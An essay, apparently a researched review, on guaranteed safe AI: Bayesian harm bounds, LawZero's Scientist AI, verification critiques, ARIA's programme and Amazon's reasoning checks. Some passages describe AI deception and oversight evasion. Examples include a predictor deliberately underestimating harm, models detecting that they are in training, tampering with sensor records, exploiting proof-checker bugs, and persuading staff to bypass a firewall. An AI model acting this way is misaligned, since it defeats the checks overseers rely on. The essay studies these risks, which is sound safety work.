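In Bayesian statistics, each theory starts with a prior probability. After new observations, its probability is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability that the theory gave to those observations. Suppose an AI running a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and three theories of the plant, equally probable at first, now stand as follows (the numbers are invented):

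| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the valve opens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The weighted average risk is about 0.043. If the operators accept any risk below 0.05, the valve opens, even though the real risk is 0.30 if B is true.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues first consider independent observations from a source that never changes. Their rule multiplies the two numbers in each row, selects the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's estimate of harm. The products are 0.0009, 0.024 and 0.018, so the rule selects theory B, whose estimate of harm is 0.30, and the guardrail blocks the action.

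To see why this works, call the true theory T and the chosen theory C′. Since C′ has the largest product,

P(T) × harm(T) ≤ P(C′) × harm(C′)

With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable, so P(T) is at least as large as P(C′). The inequality can then hold only if harm(T) is no greater than harm(C′), so the chosen estimate is at least as high as the real risk. The theorem guarantees that the true theory will eventually become the most probable, but not when. This may not have happened yet in the example, because if theory C is true, the rule gives 0.30 while the real risk is 0.90.

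An AI that acts also changes what it will observe next, so its data don't come from an unchanging source. The true theory may then never become the most probable, but it is unlikely to fall very far. Under Bayes' rule, the quantity 1/P(T) doesn't rise on average. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare it to a share price on which nobody can expect to profit: the chance that such a price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise buying and waiting would be profitable. More generally, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at all times,

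P(T given the data) ≥ δ × (prior probability of T)

With three equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, the true theory has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.0167.

The guardrail can therefore ignore theories below this level. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, the probability that the true theory stays in the set at all times is at least 1 − δ. While it is in the set, the highest harm estimate there is an upper limit on the real risk. With α = 0.016, theory C stays in the set, and the guardrail has to treat opening the valve as 90% likely to cause harm.

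### What the bound assumes

The bound's main assumption is that one of the theories is exactly true and had a prior probability above zero. No theory of a real chemical plant is exactly true. With independent data, probability then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, but such a theory can predict ordinary days very well and still be wrong about explosions. The bound also assumes exact Bayesian calculations, which are impossible for large sets of theories, so a neural network would have to approximate them. An AI that proposes actions might learn to exploit the errors in that approximation.

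The guarantee becomes more restrictive as the set of theories grows. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million, α would have to be below 0.00000005, or one in 20 million, for 95% confidence. Any theory more probable than that could then block an action, and among millions of theories, at least one will usually predict disaster.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment with a simulated gambling machine. The machine had ten levers, whose average payouts depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there were 1,024 possible theories. It exploded if a payout was too high, so seeking reward led the agent towards danger. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened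 and the agent often died. In between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the simple weighted average. The researchers list excessive caution first among their open problems, and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

The cautious set has an advantage when sensors can fail. One theory might define harm as an actual injury and another as an injury that appears in the records. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish the two theories, so both probably stay in the set. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

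### LawZero's safety case

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero (2025) in Montreal to develop Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. The nonprofit plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so its main result so far is a theoretical argument.

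*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents that argument. It addresses a danger that the earlier bound leaves aside, that the predictor itself might deliberately underestimate harm. The design has two main safeguards. First, before training, software labels most of the text as a statement by a particular source. The network would learn, for example, that a certain claim appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025, and would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Second, training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Engineers may not choose between two versions of the network by comparing how well they worked in deployment.

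The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern.

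These reasons aren't based on measurements, and the inequality adds little to them. Training regularly produces abilities that are extremely rare among random networks. The authors can reply that it produces them because they improve the score, whereas R compares predictors with similar scores. But a network that predicts schemers well may need some internal machinery for scheming, and nobody knows how often that machinery would affect the network's own answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and the organisation proposes experiments to test them. The case doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger systems that use the predictor to act.

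Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion weights while the models read a sentence. The models could identify the affected sentence, often perfectly. They could also learn from examples to distinguish random noise from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network. A model might therefore be able to tell from its internal activity that it is in training, whatever text it receives.

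### How symbolic the theories are

In principle, Scientist AI is thoroughly symbolic. Each statement about the world is a variable that is true or false. A theory is a computer program that gives an equation for every variable in terms of its causes and some random noise, and shorter programs can receive higher prior probabilities. The predictor, however, is a neural network. It takes a question and returns a number that approximates the result of a calculation over all the programs, which nobody would write down.

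A second component, the Explainer, makes some of the reasoning visible. It proposes statements relevant to a question, such as the steps of a proof sketch for a mathematical conjecture, and the predictor estimates the probability of each. People can read these statements, but the statements have no formal definitions, and the network may encode knowledge that it can't express in words. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved this problem. Lindsey's report makes it look more pressing, since Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

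### Where each design puts its trust

The insulin pump shows how the designs differ. With a gatekeeper, a network can calculate the dose, and the patient's safety depends on a mathematical model of how the body responds. Doctors can read that model and dispute it. Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with a verified dosing program on a chip that runs nothing else. The patient's safety would then depend on the specification, the proof checker and the chip instead of the network. If the specification covers blood sugar rather than dose size, the proof also needs the model of the body.

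Scientist AI would estimate from medical data how likely the proposed dose is to harm this patient. Nobody would have to write a model of the body, so the method could also work for systems that no one knows how to model, such as an economy. But the patient has to trust the data, the training method and the argument that the network reports its estimate honestly. A doctor who thinks the estimate is too low can ask for the statements it is based on, but there may be no equation to correct.

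## The case against: neural systems will win, and the world resists symbols

Skeptics make two arguments against these designs. The first is that systems that learn everything from data will outperform safer systems with hand-written parts, so few people will choose the safer ones. The second is that formal models can't describe bodies, minds and societies well enough for a proof about the model to protect them. Either problem could occur without the other.

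### The bitter lesson

The argument about competition usually starts from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). It concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation" work far better than the alternatives in the end, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same, in which case the best way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the problem. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

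Chess is the best-known case. Many programmers tried to write down what strong players understand about the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course. In notes on the essay, Nielsen identifies the winning methods as search and learning.

Sutton's second lesson is more awkward for guaranteed safe AI. He argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build in only the general methods that can discover such things. A world model that experts can audit line by line looks very much like the built-in knowledge he advises against.

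However, in each of Sutton's cases, researchers added human knowledge to make a program better at its task. A gatekeeper instead uses human knowledge to reject dangerous proposals, and the network that makes the proposals can be any size. The lesson still applies indirectly, because a crude world model forces the gatekeeper to reject good proposals too. A car whose gatekeeper always assumes icy roads has to stay 85 metres behind the car in front, and its owner may well prefer a car without a gatekeeper.

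### Hinton's objection to hybrids

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (neural networks with many layers), told European Union leaders that it would be "a huge mistake" to invest further in symbolic approaches, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Hinton compared this to investing in combustion engines in the era of electric cars. In a 2015 talk he likened symbols to the aether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. That year he also wrote a paper in *Nature* with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who now leads the work on Scientist AI. Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* recounts that they wanted to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols with "operations on large vectors" (long lists of numbers).

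These remarks give a verdict with little argument. Marcus, who has spent his career promoting hybrids, complained in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) that Hinton had not written at length about his reasons in recent years. Hinton gave an argument in a later interview with Yascha Mounk. He said symbolic AI began with conscious, deliberate reasoning and neglected perception, intuition and analogy. He thinks it works much better to start with abilities that many animals share and let reasoning come afterwards. In another interview he guessed that symbols exist only in the external world, while brains work internally on large patterns of activity. He added that the symbolic approach was perfectly reasonable to try.

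Hinton gives a good reason not to build intelligence out of rules, but it is a weak objection to a design that leaves the network unchanged and puts the symbols outside it, because a written specification is already part of the external world. Marcus lists easier formal verification among the advantages of symbols. That point has held up better than his 2022 claims that deep learning struggled with arithmetic and might be near the limits of scaling.

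### Verified tools and the tasks they leave over

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a more detailed case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing tool that about a million developers use. He declined an offer to co-author the GS AI paper because he disagreed with many of its central claims, though he supports the research as one approach among several.

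One hope he criticizes is that of proving things about a network's weights. Even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round their results, so the order of additions matters. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 101. This order can change from one run to the next. A proof that treats the weights as exact real numbers therefore describes a slightly different system from the one that runs.

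Engineers can allow for rounding by calculating an interval that must contain the true result, but these intervals tend to grow. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1. The simplest method treats the two terms in x − x as if they varied separately, so it gives an interval from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Over billions of operations, the interval can become so wide that it rules out nothing.

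Steve Omohundro discusses this problem in the comments on *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), a list of proposed projects. He expects better theorem provers to find tighter bounds on the behaviour of large networks, but he accepts that this approach may not be fruitful. Neither his own plan nor the gatekeeper requires such bounds, so Hatfield-Dodds's point about weights is sound but doesn't refute the main proposals.

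His objection to replacing networks with verified software is more damaging. He is happy to use such software where it does a job better, but he doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Companies will use networks for the remaining tasks, and somebody will still have to deal with the risks.

He also doesn't think people can stay safe by building only tools that answer questions. A user can ask the tool for the best next action, have a robot carry it out, and ask again. Automating these steps takes a few lines of code and turns the tool into an agent.

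Omohundro holds that an AI must supply a program for the task and a proof that the program is safe. If it can't, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another commenter replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. That prediction is compatible with Omohundro's claim about what people should permit. But without a law or an agreement between rivals, companies probably won't follow the rule, because doing so would put them at a disadvantage.

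### Search and learning can also write proofs

Nora Ammann argued in 2025 that the bitter lesson counts against hard-coded rules of thumb and in favour of anything that improves with more computation, such as search and learning. AI systems that write formal models or look for proofs use those methods, so on her reading, cheaper computation should help guaranteed safe AI too.

The history supports her reading. The search that won at chess is an old symbolic technique, and Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined search with neural networks. Results from software also support it. In a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI systems had to write the verified code themselves, they succeeded in 82% of cases in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark's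 team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal. He conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger share of the networks' knowledge.

But Ammann's answer has a gap, because she still wants human experts to direct the writing of world models and audit the result. Cheaper computation doesn't give experts more time to read models, so the step that makes the process trustworthy is also the one that scales worst. This may not matter much for program code, because a small checker can replace most of the reading. A model of a hospital has no such checker, because it has to be compared with the hospital itself.

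### Proofs about software and failures on Mars

Andrew Dickson made the fullest version of the argument about representation in 2024. He compares the hopes for guaranteed safe AI with what formal verification achieves in industry. His main example is the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the verification tool PropCheck to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its code. The proof didn't cover the physical process of landing, and it would have been just as valid if a defective transistor had stopped the computer.

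About half of all Mars missions have failed. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software and programming failures account for about 20% of the total risk. If verification eliminated those failures and changed nothing else, about 40% of missions would still fail.

Those percentages don't carry over to AI, where more of the danger may come from what the software decides to do. But a proof that code has no internal bugs doesn't rule out harmful decisions either. To do that, engineers have to model the consequences of those decisions, and Dickson sees five obstacles to doing so.

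| | Challenge | Limitation that Dickson expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proofs apply to symbols, not to the world | At best, guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour, over short periods |
| 2 | The threats of greatest concern are too complex to model | No strong guarantees against most of them |
| 3 | Precise models need complete data about the starting conditions | For most threats, the data will not be available in the near term |
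| 4 | AI will not greatly improve the models until it is too late | Major help only from superintelligence, if at all |
| 5 | People cannot easily check proofs about physical machines | Constant, intensive inspections of whatever the proof is about |

His clearest examples come from biology. He argues that to predict precisely how a new virus will affect a person, a computer would have to simulate the virus and the body together for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the data would be just as hard. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain mapped at that level of detail would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

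Some threats are hard even to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, so a verifier can't recognise misinformation just by checking whether each statement is true. A chatbot's developers also don't know whether a user will keep an answer private or put it in a political speech, so they can't tell whose minds they would need to model.

Dickson's fourth point is his weakest. He grants that AI will help with proofs but expects it to help less with models and specifications. Experts have already spent millions of hours on such models, he argues, and a human-level AI would only add more experts. But he imagines adding several orders of magnitude more experts, and it would be surprising if they made little difference.

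The fifth is harder to dismiss, because even a flawless proof about a DNA synthesis machine doesn't show that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. The real machine could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Someone using a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the system at all. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but she agrees that people would also have to trust the hardware.

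Dickson doesn't want to abandon verification. He expects it to make cars and drones safer, and to prevent software failures in power plants and water treatment. But he concludes that nobody should expect strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term.

### Bounds instead of certainty

Ammann's main reply is that Dickson attacks a promise she and her co-authors never made. Dickson describes advocates as hoping for failure rates of 0%, and treats anything short of that as a mere estimate. But the GS AI definition allows a proven limit on the probability of failure, relative to a stated model. The model doesn't have to predict everything. One that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature, and may not need complete data about the starting conditions.

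She applies the same idea to viruses. Scientists could pair every protein a virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells and model whether any pair would let the virus in, instead of simulating a whole body. If no pair does, the virus can't infect a human. The method would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is beyond current capabilities. It also wouldn't cover every use of DNA. Dickson notes that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell with gene-editing tools.

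Hatfield-Dodds doubts that even this much is achievable. In his talk he compares the demand for provably safe DNA to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also thinks a world model only moves the problem, because its builders must then convince everyone else that it matches reality. He would rather they list specific dangers and ask why each would or wouldn't occur.

Other readers complained that Dickson treats separate proposals as one. One commenter found his criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims fairly reasonable, if uncharitable, but objected that he then assumes the GS AI paper makes the same claims. The commenter also pointed out that Tegmark and Omohundro had asked for something narrower, such as a machine that can't make certain known pathogens, rather than a test of whether any given DNA is harmful.

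The complaint is partly fair. Tegmark and Omohundro call their plan the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AI, while the GS AI paper is much more careful. But that paper also includes the broader aim of proving that the risk of harmful uses of a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson's first two points therefore still hold in a weaker form, because nobody knows how to estimate how often a model of a human body or an election would be wrong.

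Proofs can also mislead when the definition is wrong. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* with experience in cryptography wrote that researchers in that field often prove a scheme secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". This still happens after decades of work on a problem much narrower than the safety of an AI.

### A bet about a lock

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds accused advocates of citing powerful general AI to show that guarantees matter, but citing closed, well-understood domains that exclude ordinary language to show that guarantees are feasible. He admitted that different people often make the two arguments.

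The positions are compatible if people confine a powerful AI to closed domains, as Ammann proposes. How much that would help depends on what share of valuable tasks fit inside such domains. Another commenter asked for an estimate of that share, and also asked how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of human psychology, given that the approach is meant for AI systems that might manipulate people.

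Hatfield-Dodds also called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration instead of more papers. This is too harsh for software, where the small operating-system kernel seL4 already has a complete formal proof. Ammann argues that extending such work to critical software would be valuable even if it never led to guarantees for physical systems. Hatfield-Dodds's challenge is stronger for physical systems, and he has backed it with money.

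The eighth project on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux" and predicted that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber bet $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, there is no formally verified design or fewer than three locks have been built to it. Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick such a lock by the end of 2027 and failed. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the lock-pickers may study it in advance.

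At these odds, Goldhaber profits on average only if his chance of winning is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. He later wrote that he put his chance below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. He didn't concede, since he was unsure how much AI alone might achieve. The first deadline is the end of December 2026.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, that will be evidence about effort and funding more than about what is possible. Commenters on the terms immediately asked what counts as picking, and whether the proof would cover an electronic device shaped like a key that adjusts its own notches. Omohundro answered that every security claim is relative to a class of attackers. He would also separate the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a lock-picker learns nothing from the part they can reach. So even for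 a small metal object that engineers understand well, much of the difficulty is deciding what to prove.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the dispute comes down to seven factual questions:

1. Can engineers make a large network obey a logical rule on every output?
2. When a network supplies the symbols in such a rule, do they stand for the right things?
3. Can people or AI systems describe enough of the world in programs that people can check?
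4. Can anyone write down what we want to protect as a formal specification?
5. How much do proofs cost, and how much of a real system do they cover?
6. Can people still read learned rules and programs once these reach a realistic size?
7. Do hybrid systems perform as well as end-to-end neural ones?

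## The middle position: neural models write, and a small checker verifies

A third group of researchers expects general neural models to keep improving and wants them to write the code, the world models and the proofs. People read and approve the specification, and a small program checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the neural models.

A recent project with zlib, a compression library in almost every computer, shows how this divides the work. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann describes how a team at the Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the library in Lean and prove this statement:

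decompress(compress(x)) = x, for every file x

Anyone can read that line, however long the program and the proof are. It guarantees that no data gets lost, but not that files get smaller, since a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

Some proofs are too long for a person to read. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines. A person reading one line per second, eight hours a day, would need about 25 working years to finish them. Confidence in the result therefore has to come from the checker and the statement of each property.

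A proof checker also gives AI systems better feedback than tests do, as David Dalrymple argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). A model can learn to write code that passes the tests but fails elsewhere, whereas a proof has to cover every case. But a model under pressure to produce proofs might also find a bug in the checker that lets a false one through. Ammann suggests verifying the proof checkers themselves.

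The method can extend to machines. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for the ARIA programme that she directs, gives the example of a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V to every state of a system. Suppose V is zero only when a power grid is running at the right frequency, and a proof shows that, for every state in the model,

V(next state) ≤ 0.9 × V(current state)

Then V shrinks by at least a tenth at each step, and after 44 steps it is below 1% of its starting value. Proving the condition for a single step is therefore enough to cover the grid's whole future. Finding a suitable V by hand may be hopeless if a neural network controls the grid, but an AI can train a second network to serve as V. The "next state" comes from a model of the grid, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

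### ARIA's original plan

ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme began with the gatekeeper design and has moved towards the middle position. Dalrymple, the GS AI paper's first author, published the original plan in early 2024. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped these demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

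ARIA divided the work into tools for writing world models and specifications, machine learning to produce AI that could use them, and applications. By April 2025 it had nine research teams working on the applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One ARIA-funded team, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people working in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

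ARIA offered £18m to a single founding team for the main machine-learning phase, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). It cancelled the phase in November 2025, before choosing a team. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the phase immediately.

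ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications, in which software controls equipment or industrial processes, but let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous AI away from the public, which ARIA now considers false. Putting a gatekeeper in front of one copy of a powerful model does not prevent misuse of another copy that anyone can use through a chat window.

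### The turn to tools and cybersecurity

Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become technical adviser. According to her plan, timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI. She has moved the £18m into the tools.

One of these is a common language for models that mix software, physical processes and chance. Another is a database that can require a proof before accepting a new statement, so that thousands of AI agents can build on each other's results without trusting each other. ARIA also wants interfaces that help people audit specifications, for instance by showing unusual cases and hidden assumptions. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

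The first applications are in cybersecurity, where AI has made it much easier to find exploitable bugs. Companies can use the same models to find and patch bugs. But Ammann points out that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, and that defenders then need extra time to install each patch, often on old systems they can't easily switch off. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once, and DARPA's HACMS project had already shown that verified flight software could withstand expert attackers. Dalrymple's favourite candidate was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, whose equipment once communicated over dedicated wires and now often uses the internet.

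ARIA is funding eight projects with £22m. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android phones. In its funding call, ARIA asked teams to work in eight-week sprints, with an independent group attacking what they had built in each sprint. These projects should provide better evidence than another position paper, because they will show whether the attackers managed to break the software.

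### What ARIA's change of course concedes

ARIA planned to pay specialists to develop AI for a particular formal method, but general models made most of that work seem unnecessary before ARIA spent the money. This is a strong example of Sutton's bitter lesson. Ammann's pessimism about an agreement on gatekeepers also fits the skeptics' prediction that companies won't accept strict proof requirements while their rivals work without them.

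The programme has turned to cybersecurity, the area where even Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds think verification is useful. ARIA's stated reasons for stopping the cyber-physical work were timing and public access to dangerous AI, not failure of the models. The decision is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone can model a hospital or a power grid well enough, and the planned phase that might have provided stronger evidence won't take place. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and describes a controller with a runtime monitor and a backup as one possible product.

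The larger concession is that the programme has given up the gatekeeper, which would have limited what a powerful AI could do. A verified firewall protects one possible target from attack, and an AI could still get past it by persuading an employee to hand over a password. If the new programme succeeds, critical software will be much safer, but people will need other ways to control the most capable systems.

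The new plan also relies on AI more than the small checker might suggest. Ammann's open questions include how much help people can get from AI systems that may not be well aligned, and whether to assume that the leading models will stay steerable through 2030. A checker that catches invalid proofs can't detect a requirement missing from the specification. If an AI drafts a 300-page specification for a payment system and leaves out one way to move money, every proof may pass, and a human reader has to notice the gap.

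### Marcus and the code interpreter

If a language model with a proof checker is a neurosymbolic system, many ordinary products may be too. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) argues that they are, and discusses the code interpreter that OpenAI introduced in 2023. The model writes a short Python program, a conventional interpreter runs it, and the model uses the result in its answer. Hinton had said in 2018 that recent progress came from data and not "from people putting programs inside". Gary Marcus replies that OpenAI then put programs inside. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who considers the combination neurosymbolic by "universally accepted definitions".

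Marcus has evidence that the interpreter helps. Researchers at Apple asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, without writing code. The models failed with eight rings, which require 255 moves. Models did much better when another group let them write a program for the puzzle. xAI's Grok 4 also did far better on a difficult exam when it could use tools.

Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, extends the argument to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, which he compares to the symbolic AI of the field's founders. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. The leak can't support that conclusion, because nearly all software is full of if-then branches, and counting them doesn't show how much they contribute.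 Measuring their contribution would require running the same code with a weaker model, and the same model with simpler code.

Critics object that Marcus defines "neurosymbolic" so broadly that there is nothing left to argue about. If a chatbot with a calculator counts, then almost everyone already builds hybrids, and skeptics such as Hinton have lost the argument even though their views haven't changed. Some also accuse Marcus of retreating to a weaker claim after years of criticising language models. That is partly unfair, because he wrote in 2018 that deep learning should remain as one tool among many, and he regards today's hybrids as only a starting point.

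Sutton still disagrees. He says in Scientific American that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Using a Python interpreter is consistent with his view, because the interpreter contains no human knowledge about medicine or chess, and the language model decides what to calculate with it. Each man can therefore count the same product as a success for his own approach.

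The code interpreter fits the broad definition of a neurosymbolic system, but it provides very little safety because it runs whatever the model writes. If a chatbot used one to calculate an insulin dose, the arithmetic would be right, but the answer could still be 400 units. The line of code that limits every command to 10 units is much simpler than a Python interpreter, but the model can't bypass it.

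*Forethought* (2026) uses "neurosymbolic" in a narrower sense. In its system, small language models make judgements that are hard to formalise, such as whether one sentence implies another, while ordinary code controls which step runs next and checks every output. Its "verification" combines checks on individual outputs with testing, and doesn't prove that the whole system is correct.

### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

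Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a hybrid that checks chatbots' answers against written rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains how it works. A customer uploads a document, such as an employee benefits policy. Language models turn the document into logical rules about a set of variables, and the customer reviews and tests the rules. When the chatbot is in use, language models translate each exchange into values for those variables, and a reasoning program checks the values against the rules. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the underlying method uses rules written in SMT-LIB, a standard language for programs that determine whether a set of conditions can all be true together.

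Suppose a company gives parental leave to full-time employees who have worked there for at least a year. The rule might be:

eligible ↔ (full_time ∧ months ≥ 12)

The sign ↔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". An employee writes that she has worked full-time for 8 months, and the chatbot tells her that she is eligible. This translates to full_time = true, months = 8, eligible = true. These values contradict the rule, so the service reports the answer as invalid and cites the rule. If she had worked full-time for 14 months, the answer would follow from the rule and be valid. If she mentioned the 14 months but not that she works full-time, the answer would be possible but unproven, and the service would point out the unstated assumption.

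The logic is exact, but it starts from a language model's translation of the conversation. If she writes "I started in March" and the model translates this as months = 3, the program will reason correctly from a false premise. AWS uses several models for the translation, and the service can report that a passage is too ambiguous to judge.

A valid result also covers only what the variables express. In AWS's example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to submit homework late. The claim might pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service only reports its findings and does not block answers itself. The customer's software decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask another question.

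AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This figure describes how accurately the service classifies answers, not how many of the chatbot's answers are right. "Up to" also means that 99% is the best result, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy.

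The figure also doesn't measure how many wrong answers the service approves. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, and the service approves 99% of the correct ones, or 891. If it also approves 20 of the 100 wrong answers, about 2% of the approved answers are wrong. If it approves 50, about 5% are wrong. Either rate might be acceptable for questions about parental leave, but both are thousands of times higher than the one-in-a-million risks that advocates of GS AI have in mind.

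In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning* (2026), Cook, who leads Amazon's work in this area, says that companies often hold back AI agents because they don't trust them, and that neurosymbolic AI is "the only way" to provide that trust. A program that moves money between bank accounts needs it, though one that helps someone write poetry doesn't. Cook would specify what each agent may do, confine it to those actions and then prove properties of the whole system, for example that a bank's agents never pass information from its consumer business to its investment business. Runtime's *Old meets new* (2025) reports that AWS launched a product that year for the second step, which restricts how agents use their tools. This product is closer to a gatekeeper than the answer checks are, because it applies to actions.

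"The only way" is too strong, since banks trust employees and unverified software and use audits, spending limits and insurance to deal with mistakes. Cook's argument is more convincing where exact rules already exist and mistakes are expensive. He admits that translating ordinary language into logic is difficult, and that searching for a proof can take impractically long on larger problems. People also disagree about what their rules mean, and complex rules can contain contradictions that nobody notices until someone tries to write the rules in logic. Amazon's staff had this trouble when they tried to agree on exactly what AWS's policies meant.

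## Can a network be made to obey a logical constraint on every output?

Amazon's checks apply to an answer that a chatbot has already written. Engineers can also build a rule into the last step of a network, so that the network can't produce an answer that breaks it. As with the insulin pump's 10-unit limit, nobody has to understand the weights to enforce the rule. A computer can enforce some rules almost instantly, but others take too long even to prepare.

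### Discouraging violations

An older and weaker approach is to train the network to follow the rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, did this with a penalty called semantic loss. For a formula α, it is

semantic loss = −log Σ P(x), summed over all assignments x that satisfy α

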